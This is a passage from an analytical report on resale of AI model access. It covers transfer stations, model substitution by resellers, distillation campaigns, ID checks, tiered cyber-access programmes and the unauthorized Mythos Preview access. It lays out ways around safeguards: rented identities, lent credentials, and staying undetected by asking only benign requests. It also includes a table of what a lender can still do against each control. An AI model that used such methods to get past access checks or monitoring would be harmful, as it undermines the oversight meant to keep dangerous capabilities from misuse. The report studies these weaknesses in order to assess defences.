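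Operators can also profit by delivering less than the customer paid for. They may send a request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's, or make a task use more tokens than it needs. Rotating between accounts also wastes money unintentionally, because it loses the stored text of earlier exchanges and the customer pays full price for the model to read it again.

The last source of profit is the customers' data. An operator can record every prompt and answer, and records of programmers working with Claude would be valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said the real money is in this data. But Qian acknowledges that nobody has verified whether operators systematically sell these logs, or to whom. Collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin are available online, which is consistent with such sales but doesn't prove them.

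Qian nevertheless concludes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which goes beyond the evidence. Qian also argues that operators need this income to charge 5–10% of the official price. That may be wrong, because the seller that Okta found charges about as little and attributes its low price entirely to free credits.

Criminals also sell access that they have stolen from paying customers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes Okta's analysis of data that criminals released in August 2026 from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. A session token lets someone stay logged in without entering the password again. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he had not authorised, and an organisation's charges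 reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

A thief with a session token doesn't have to pass an ID check. Anthropic's ID check may not apply to accounts with free cloud credits either, because the customer signs up with Amazon or Google. Much of the supply may therefore not require a rented identity.

Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, and reports that it has not yet seen one used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence that passkeys prevent fraud, since fraudsters have no reason to set them up while so many services accept a password. Okta also sells passkey technology. Passkeys could make automated sign-ups more expensive, but someone willing to lend an account could create one as easily as anyone else.

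### What the customer actually gets

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test of this market so far, compared the models that resellers advertised with the models they supplied. It studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect model access in restricted regions without documenting its source. The term covers much the same services as "transfer station".

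The team began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose public code used a language model through an API, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. The team then searched other public code for the same server addresses and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Many customers are therefore probably researchers with ordinary reasons for wanting a better model.

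People who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid Chinese company registration. Eleven used open-source software made for redistributing AI access, so setting up a service requires little original work. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished the paper.

Between September and December 2025 the team tested three services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. It tested the same eight models on each service, all from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and none of them Claude. This made 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one service.

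To identify the model behind each endpoint, the team sent it a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this fingerprint test. Another three seemed to be the right model but matched it poorly. In tests on endpoints the team had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of 24 correctly labeled endpoints would fail, so error in the method can't explain 11 failures.

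However, some of the failures don't look like attempts to cheat the customer. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. Some operators may have used whatever they had, although one charged about seven times the official price for the older model it advertised. In the other seven, the closest match was a weaker model or an older version.

The team's identification of particular substitutes is less certain. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, most resembled a small open Chinese model. But its scores on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and such a small model seems unlikely to have done so well. A separate statistical test also found that the answers from both services differed from the official GPT-5's. Both services were therefore probably providing something other than the official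 GPT-5, though perhaps not the small model that the fingerprint suggested.

The worst result came from endpoints whose fingerprints matched the right model, so a fingerprint check alone would have missed the problem. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from US medical licensing exams through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Its score on a legal reasoning test also fell by more than 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

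The three resellers' medical answers agreed with the official ones at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The team could not determine why. All three may have bought access from the same wholesaler, which would fit Qian's description of the supply chain.

The resellers' models did much better on mathematics and science tests, where one reseller's models averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official ones and the other two averaged 6.46 and 9.81 points below. The team found no relationship between price and lost accuracy. They claim this refutes the idea that paying more buys better service, but with only 24 endpoints, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

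A person who pays for a restricted model may not get it. Seven of the 24 endpoints matched a weaker or older model, and three more had the right model but failed badly on the medical test, so ten (42%) appear to have been worse than advertised. Sellers should be more tempted to substitute another model when the advertised one is restricted, because genuine access would cost them more and fewer customers would know what the real model's answers look like.

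This protects the public a little, because someone looking for a missing step in making a weapon may not be able to recognise a wrong answer, whereas a programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run. A careful buyer could test the service on questions with known answers, although the medical result shows that a model can do well in one subject and badly in another.

However, substitution isn't a dependable safeguard, because a buyer might get a model that is less useful for causing harm or one that refuses less often. The team also tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests. In one test, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.01 through the official service to 0.05 through one reseller.

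Some sellers cheat their customers more directly. Okta contacted one who wanted $40 for a new account with an AI video company and claimed it would last longer than a stolen one. The seller falsely promised that the free trial would turn into a paid membership. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

### The accounts behind the distillation campaigns

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure breaks down the distillation campaigns by company. Of the more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 (less than 1%) from DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

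The roughly 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. The cost model assumed that its hypothetical bulk user got 1,000 queries from each account before a ban, which was about the right size. But Anthropic says that Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to detect. A bulk user can apparently get several thousand exchanges from an account by varying how it reaches the model.

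Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies mainly on the basis of network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has not published the underlying data, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported.

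Some of the evidence is also less conclusive than it sounds. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's operation moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but ordinary customers of a transfer station might well have done the same. The repetitive prompts are stronger evidence, because a programmer has little reason to send tens of thousands of variations on one request.

Qian argues that Anthropic and a White House memo of April 2026 mistake a broad market for a tool of a few Chinese companies. Qian and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests, because Anthropic also says that the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, including the one that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic does not say whether those 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, most of the 24,000 also served ordinary customers,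 so the total reflects the size of one reseller more than the scale of distillation.

The network had accounts on both Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms. Anthropic responded by sharing information with cloud companies and other AI developers, and by tightening checks on student accounts, startups and security research programmes, which it called the routes most commonly exploited. All three can bring benefits such as a discount or more trust, so they are worth more to an evader than an ordinary account.

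Anthropic has also tried to make its answers less useful to distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to alter a conversation's history, which had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning. In the cost model, this restriction makes access less valuable to distillers, who may then stop buying accounts even if they remain cheap. It does not stop someone who wants one dangerous answer and has no use for the model's reasoning.

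### New rules for companies and resellers

Chinese companies could once use Claude through subsidiaries in countries that Anthropic serves. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* prohibited this in September 2025 by excluding organisations controlled from places such as China, wherever they operate. The exclusion covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places.

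Okta reports that Anthropic also developed a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had decided to remove the system because it had other detection methods. A time zone is a crude signal, since it covers many honest customers in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from 12 November 2026, including those using cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. The 12 November rules would therefore make a good before-and-after test only if Anthropic also began to enforce them more strictly.

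An ownership rule is also harder to check than a passport. A company's registration may name a director and a shareholder who are acting for somebody else, which is the corporate version of lending an identity. The emails in *Global Shell Games* showed that many firms that set up companies do not insist on knowing who the real owners are.

OpenAI's new rule is a bigger change because it applies to resellers themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), services that connect users directly to OpenAI's models have needed its approval since 20 November. They must also meet its safety requirements and investigate suspected violations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that using a model only for an app's own features does not by itself require approval.

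Huxiu adds that resellers must coordinate their bans so that a customer banned by one service cannot move to another. That requires them to know who their customers are. The service with 2 million users lets people log in with a crypto wallet and pay anonymously, so Huxiu expects it either to change its business substantially or to stop selling OpenAI's models. Even if a reseller checks identities, a banned customer could return under a rented identity.

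The rule resembles a crypto exchange requiring a smaller exchange to check its own customers, and it has the same weakness. An approved reseller has good reason to investigate its customers because it could lose its approval, but a transfer station operator who hides behind other people's accounts won't apply for approval. The rule may still help OpenAI act against that operator, since passing on other people's requests without approval is now a violation even if every request is harmless. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that breaking its rules can lead to loss of access or other penalties.

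Huxiu argues that OpenAI could shut down all the transfer stations but prefers to keep some because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can report distillation. This is the article's interpretation, and OpenAI has not said it. It is doubtful that OpenAI could shut them all down, given how quickly suppliers replace banned accounts. In early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, and nobody has published figures on its effect.

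Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in November that resellers break the law and that the US government already has the tools to act against them. Resellers that advertise openly evidently don't expect much punishment, so prosecution could deter them. But operators in Beijing are beyond the reach of American police. US cases would probably have more effect on people elsewhere who supply accounts or handle payments, like the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers.

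China could punish the operators more easily, as it did people who lent bank and SIM cards, but those cards were used to defraud Chinese citizens, while a transfer station mostly gives Chinese programmers something they want. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubted that Washington's plans would worry Chinese AI companies. According to Zhou, the accusations of distillation had not, by mid-October, led the US to put any of the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology.

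### Accounts closed after a passport check

Holders of Russian passports reported losing their accounts after an ID check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes similar reports from users who said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport. Others said they could still use Claude.

Anthropic's rules concern where people are and who owns their company, not their citizenship. The reports may be mixed because Anthropic had already flagged some accounts that somebody had used from China. EconoTimes notes that an ID check can follow such access. People with Chinese passports are more likely than others to visit China, so they could lose accounts more often even if nobody at Anthropic considered nationality. That would not explain every case. Users who lost their accounts are also more likely to post about it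 than users who passed the check.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that Anthropic did not know most users' nationality. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone for nearly three weeks. If nationality played a part in the account closures, it could have affected only people who had shown their documents.

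This gives some honest users a reason to avoid verification. A Russian programmer in Armenia who has read these complaints may decide that submitting a passport is riskier than using a friend's account or a transfer station. Anthropic could reduce that risk by publishing how many accounts it closes after ID checks, broken down by nationality and reason.

### Did ID checks change prices or supply?

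If Anthropic's ID checks had made accounts much scarcer, transfer stations should have become more expensive after April 2026. The available prices show no sign of this, but nobody has tracked the same sellers over time.

| Source | Date | Price compared with the official one | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | The same, 9% higher and about 7 times higher | Three examples from two services, none for Claude |
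| Qian | May 2026 | 10–30% | Public discussions among users and sellers |
| Okta | July 2026 | 5–15% | One seller's website |
| Huxiu | October 2026 | 5–30% | Trade article on services using pools of accounts |

The first row covers different models and services, so prices did not necessarily fall between 2025 and 2026. The later figures may not be fully independent of each other, because Okta also gives a general discount of 70–90%, the same as Qian's, and cites the website that published Qian's article. The 5–15% figure from the seller's own site is the best evidence that very cheap access was still on offer three months after the checks began.

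The checks may have had an effect even though prices held steady, since asking prices also hardly moved after Twitter's sweep of fake accounts. A transfer station under pressure could keep its price the same and send more requests to a cheaper model, and its customers might not notice for some time.

A rented identity would also add little to the price of a heavily used account. If an operator pays $200 for a monthly subscription and $30 for someone to pass the ID check, about what a Worldcoin registration cost, the operator's costs rise by 15%. A seller who charged 10% of the official price would then have to charge 11.5%, an increase that would be hard to notice among the differences between sellers' prices.

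The calculation is very different for accounts that an operator opens only for the free credit. Sold at 5–15% of the official price, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so an operator who had to pay $30 for a face and passport would lose money on every account. The seller Okta found was still in business in July, which suggests that few of its accounts had faced such a check, or that willing lenders charge much less than $30. Checking everyone who claims free credits could therefore end some of the cheapest supply, though someone who wanted a single session could still pay for it.

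The evidence on supply suggests the market was still large. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba used their more than 25,000 accounts in the weeks just after the checks began. They may have opened many of them earlier, but it was evidently still possible to run that many at once. The checks were also selective. Qian, who was using Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore, had never had to complete one.

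This evidence does not show whether sellers can supply the most restricted models. The two services that Okta described in detail offered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not list Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That may be because ordinary accounts could not reach Mythos, or because free credits did not cover the more expensive models.

Researchers could measure the effect of ID checks by buying a small amount of access from the same 20 sellers every week and recording the price, how long each purchase kept working and which model answered. If Anthropic extended its checks to more accounts on a known date, a rise in the price per genuine answer in the following weeks would be good evidence that the checks had worked.

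## Vetted access to restricted models: the rules and the Mythos Preview case

The two resellers that Okta described in detail did not list Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic reserves for approved users, partly for cybersecurity reasons. Attackers and defenders both want to find software flaws and show that they can be exploited, so an AI company can't reliably tell the two groups apart by their requests. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also ask who the user is and whether they have permission to test the system. Their trusted access programmes for cybersecurity are probably the strictest identity-based controls on AI now in use.

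### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security professionals, which replaced a single level in October 2026. Approved users get fewer refusals from Claude's cyber safeguards, but every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws doesn't require approval.

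| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
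| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access go through Anthropic's usual ID check and describe their security work, and organisations must also pass the business check. The published requirements don't include proof of professional qualifications, even though this tier covers the Mythos models.

Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority approves each test. It must also show professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead cite an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Small firms without either need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified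 testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, because most operators only need help with defence.

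The security rules also become stricter with each tier. Defense Access currently requires a second login factor and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived keys. Organisations in the upper tiers must already attest that they use phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, which lets the employer control access centrally. Anthropic is inconsistent about API keys in the upper tiers. Its application checklist allows keys that the organisation replaces every seven days, but its setup instructions for the developer console require administrators to turn keys off.

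Anthropic normally keeps data on how participants use the models to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and others will be able to store the data in their own cloud systems under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes the scheme as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring.

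Approval covers only an organisation's internal work. A firm that wants to use Claude for its customers must apply again for each service. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and customers never send prompts or see raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

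OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April 2026 it added levels and opened the programme to more users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to give only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak. By August it had two tiers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

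Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red is for more advanced testing and, with a few exceptions, accepts only organisations. Blue reduces refusals from some general models but does not by itself loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. Red loosens those safeguards and includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which a Red organisation can use only after a separate approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of customers would have it at first.

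OpenAI is therefore stricter than Anthropic about what an approved individual can use, and it also requires more secure logins from individuals. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, since 1 October they have needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret that can't be copied off it. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration and doesn't accept a passkey on a phone or computer instead. The account must also use a security setting that, according to another OpenAI help page, disables recovery by text message or email, so a thief who takes over someone's phone number can't use it to reset the login.

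, so a thief who takes over someone's phone number can't use it to reset the login.

If an individual's security setup lapses, OpenAI can withdraw approval and require another ID check. It has also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process and asked them to reapply. OpenAI has not published how many people this affected or whether any of them should have failed the original check.

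OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for organisations. The verification firm Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. Daybreak Red requires single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and any use for outside customers, and refers firms with such plans to a partner programme.

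Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) listed stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems among the activities that OpenAI still blocked. The current rules also forbid unauthorised attacks, and the model may refuse even approved users if a request looks like offensive cyber activity or is too ambiguous.

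OpenAI's May announcement also includes an example in which the response depended on the account's access level. A user asked the model to try an attack on a named server. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access declined and offered defensive help, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test machine. The request contained no proof that the user was allowed to attack the server. OpenAI relied on its earlier vetting of the customer, which would not help if someone else had borrowed the account.

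OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should make the model less likely to attack the wrong system by accident, but someone renting an account could tell it that the wrong system is authorised.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic's cyber programme keeps Claude's biology safeguards in place in every tier, so someone who borrowed a penetration tester's account would get no extra help with a dangerous pathogen.

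Biologists have a separate reason to want fewer restrictions, because vaccine research can involve the same knowledge as weapons development. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it invited both biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations to apply for access.

The cyber rules would be hard to apply directly to biology. A penetration tester can show written permission from the owner of a computer system, but nobody owns a virus in the same sense. A biology programme would probably have to rely more on the applicant's employer, laboratory and research record. These can show that the applicant is a real scientist, but not who wrote a particular question.

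### What each requirement protects against

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how much any of these requirements reduces misuse or account sharing, so the matches in the table are based on analysis rather than measured effects.

| Requirement | Main threat it addresses | What a willing lender could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stolen passwords and login codes | Log in for the renter |
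| Expiring or banned API keys | Stolen or leaked keys | Submit the renter's requests personally |
| Controlled devices and approved network addresses | Access from unknown computers | Use an approved computer on the renter's behalf |
| User limits and named teams | An organisation enrolling outsiders | Share one enrolled user's access |
| Retained data | Misuse that nobody notices at the time | Act before anyone reviews the records |
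| Proof of professional work | False claims to need access | Pass honestly and lend later |
| Limits on serving customers | Proxy services | Serve customers secretly |
| Safeguards that stay on | Harmful requests from anyone | Nothing extra |

Phishing-resistant login works only with the real website, so a criminal can't trick someone into entering a reusable code on a fake one. It protects much less against malware that steals a session token after the user has logged in, as happened on many of the infected computers that Okta studied. Company-controlled devices should reduce that risk, especially if they have the malware protection that Anthropic requires in its top tier.

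A physical key also makes lending slightly less convenient, because the lender can't send it in a message. But OpenAI requires two ways to sign in, so a lender could hand over one and use the other to take the account back. Renters would have the same reason to distrust lenders as they do in the markets for ordinary accounts.

Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The criminals in an earlier Anthropic report used one for roughly three weeks. If keys expired after seven days, a thief who stole one at a random point in its life would have three and a half days to use it on average. But an employee could keep creating new keys for a friend unless the organisation stopped them.

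Every organisation administrator counts towards Anthropic's limit of 75 or 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. It can add only members of the team named in its application, which gives it a good reason to keep the list short.

However, Anthropic seems to know much less about those users than about the applicant. It asks an in-house team for its name, its leader and its approximate size, and relies on the organisation to attest to background checks. The published rules don't mention Anthropic checking each member's ID. So if the US government repeated its June 2026 order to shut out foreign nationals, Anthropic might still have to ask each organisation for its users' nationalities.

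Defense Access, the lower tier, spreads access further. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers everyone in the organisation, with no default limit on the number of people. An individual account covers only its owner, but a broker looking for a lender would probably still find this tier the easiest to reach. The broker would need a person with a passport and a convincing description of security work, not an accredited firm with a record of testing.

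Vetting organisations should raise the price of renting access, although the lender may be an employee rather than the organisation itself. If one employee shares an account, a firm could lose access for all 75 users, while the employee mainly risks a job and perhaps prosecution. Suppose the employee would lose $75,000 in wages if the employer found out, and puts the chance of that at 2%. By the lending condition, the employee should want at least $1,500, which is 50 times the $30 that the lender in the earlier example wanted. A renter who valued access at $50,000 would still pay it.

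Retained data can raise that price further by making detection more likely. If the employee thought the chance of discovery was 20%, the minimum rent would rise to $15,000. Retention has this effect only if someone examines the records. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, and for now it limits access through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't support that review. Even good records identify the account rather than the person who asked the question, so an investigator would first find the lender.

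Data retention also puts honest customers at risk. A security firm's conversations with Claude may describe flaws that its clients have not yet fixed, so a store of these conversations would be very valuable to a thief. Both companies are therefore developing ways to monitor misuse without keeping ordinary copies of conversations. OpenAI generally requires a system called Private Safety Processing for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. It is too early to know whether companies can detect account sharing as well with these systems as with retained records.

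The rules on outside customers address the weakness that investigators found in nested crypto exchanges, where the larger exchange couldn't see who was placing an order. In Anthropic's managed services, an approved firm's staff must at least handle each job and review the result. Some other companies' platforms can also give their users Defense or Red Team Access, but those users must apply through Anthropic's own verification portal. An unapproved proxy service could avoid these rules, as it could OpenAI's rule for resellers, by hiding its customers.

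US government involvement should make it harder for a foreign state or a fake contractor to claim that it tests power grids, because the government can check some claims that a private company can't. But government vetting did not stop Minh Vong and John Kurrle from lending their names, because it could not ensure that they would do the work themselves.

The remaining safeguards don't depend on knowing who is asking. If a model refuses to deploy malware for an approved tester, it should also refuse a renter using the tester's account. These safeguards also lead to more refusals of legitimate work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn approved users to expect some.

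### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a scheme to give a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own systems. The group included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement.

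According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with information from another company's data breach.

Bloomberg's account came from an unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration are fairly good evidence that the group had access, but most of the details depend on this one source. The person also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

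Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that the activity appeared to involve an outside development platform rather than the systems that serve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic did not name the vendor, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026).

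The access lasted at least two weeks. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had it. The technology site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since, so outsiders cannot say when the access ended.

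The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks and avoided cyberattacks so that Anthropic would not notice. This may help explain why the story came from a journalist's source rather than from Anthropic. Software that looks for malicious requests cannot detect an unauthorised person who asks only for ordinary help. Anthropic would have had to notice an unfamiliar computer, an odd pattern of logins, or several people apparently using one person's account. It may have noticed something before Bloomberg did, but it has not said so.

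If the report is right, someone with legitimate access to a restricted model shared that access with people who had none. A better passport check would probably not have stopped this, because the insider was authorised to use the model.

The case doesn't show that a paid rental market exists for restricted models. No report mentions a payment, a broker or an advertisement, and the group used the credentials of one of its own members. That member may have shared access out of friendship or curiosity, or to impress the others. Tim Mackey, who works for the security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos had effectively been a challenge. People who see it that way may lend access for free, and a survey of black-market prices would not detect that lending.

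The case also doesn't test the rules Anthropic uses now, because it happened six months before the three tiers began and through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, not a customer that had applied for access. The current rules for customers don't describe how Anthropic supervises its contractors. Company-controlled devices and approved networks would probably have made this kind of sharing harder, but only if the contractor had to use them too.

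David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. Forty organisations with 75 users each would have 3,000 users. If each user independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing access in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. With 25 users per organisation, the chance would still be 63%. The true rate of sharing is unknown, but it would have to be very low for a programme of that size to avoid a single case.

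The case does not support Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have obtained the model because a random online group had. China has far more resources than a group of hobbyists, but this group had a member with legitimate access, and the case does not show whether China had one too.

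## What the evidence predicts for controls on dangerous capabilities

Well before a private forum gained access to Mythos Preview, people disagreed about whether vetting could keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong people. Supporters of access controls mostly think of the many people a check would turn away, while doubters think of the few who would get past it, so both could be right about the group they have in mind.

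### The case for checking who asks

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the most confident case for access controls. Some questions are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul's example is the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, but it could also help someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The model receives the same words from both, and either can invent a reassuring explanation. Wybitul therefore proposes that models refuse such questions by default and answer only users who have proved something about themselves outside the conversation.

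The proof a user must provide depends on the subject. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, a moderately risky topic requires an ID check, and a high-risk topic requires a biosafety certificate. Wybitul also expects default refusals to hinder people who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces, because they would need a credential for each piece.

Wybitul is probably right that requiring verification would be cheap. Commercial ID checks have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and an existing safety filter already refuses about 0.5% by mistake. Wybitul's claim that companies can make the requirements strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries" is weaker. Wybitul discusses surveillance, data leaks and honest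 researchers who can't get a certificate, but not verified users who lend their access.

Google DeepMind relies less on vetting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents it as one of several protections, along with training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and preventing theft of the models. Each protection has known weaknesses, and Google DeepMind doubts that training can ever make a model refuse all harmful requests. The approach can still work despite some identity rental, because someone using a rented identity still faces the refusals and the monitoring.

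Supporters of "differential access" want defenders to get powerful cyber tools before attackers do, and they accept that a determined state may steal a similar model or build its own. By that standard, a programme that vets its users can succeed even if some attackers get in, provided that it helps defenders more than attackers.

### The case against

Qian argues that every control AI companies have added has produced a trade in evading it. A programmer in a country the company doesn't serve and a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon could plausibly get access through the same kind of proxy, and in both cases the AI company would see only the proxy.

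In June 2026, after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the security blog Infostealers predicted that AI companies would adopt bank-style identity checks and that criminals would defeat them with synthetic identities and mule accounts. It called crypto a "direct and undeniable precedent". That is too strong, because although verified exchange accounts are for sale, hardly anyone has tested how many of them work.

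*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also finds current defences against distillation inadequate. Intermediaries can hide a user's identity, location and total usage, but not the requests themselves, because the model has to process them.

Qian shows that a terrorist could get around ID checks by using someone else's account, but does not show that any terrorist has done so. Such an account would also give the terrorist only the access that ordinary users have. Under Wybitul's scheme, the riskiest answers would require a certificate that few people hold, and a broker with thousands of accounts in villagers' names might have none that qualify. Qian's argument is therefore strong against ID checks on ordinary accounts but much weaker against professional vetting.

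### The price of an identity for three evaders

Anthropic's figures from February 2026 allow a rough test of the cost formula. The distillers made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. If every account had needed a rented identity at $30, and every identity had worked, they would have paid $720,000, while someone who wanted a single session would have paid $30.

The $30 figure comes from the trade in Worldcoin registrations, so it could easily be wrong for AI accounts. A more direct figure appeared in late November 2026. Antipov (2026) writes in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that the Hong Kong news site HK01 found Claude accounts in Indonesians' names on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, or about $50 to $340. The price depended on the subscription plan, so part of it paid for Claude rather than the identity. These are also only asking prices,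 and the sellers offered no protection against a later ban.

Antipov also relays a viral post by someone who claimed to have ridden a motorbike 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass the check in person. Nobody has confirmed the story. It fits Qian's report that agents recruit real people in poorer countries, but the poster could have got the idea from such reports.

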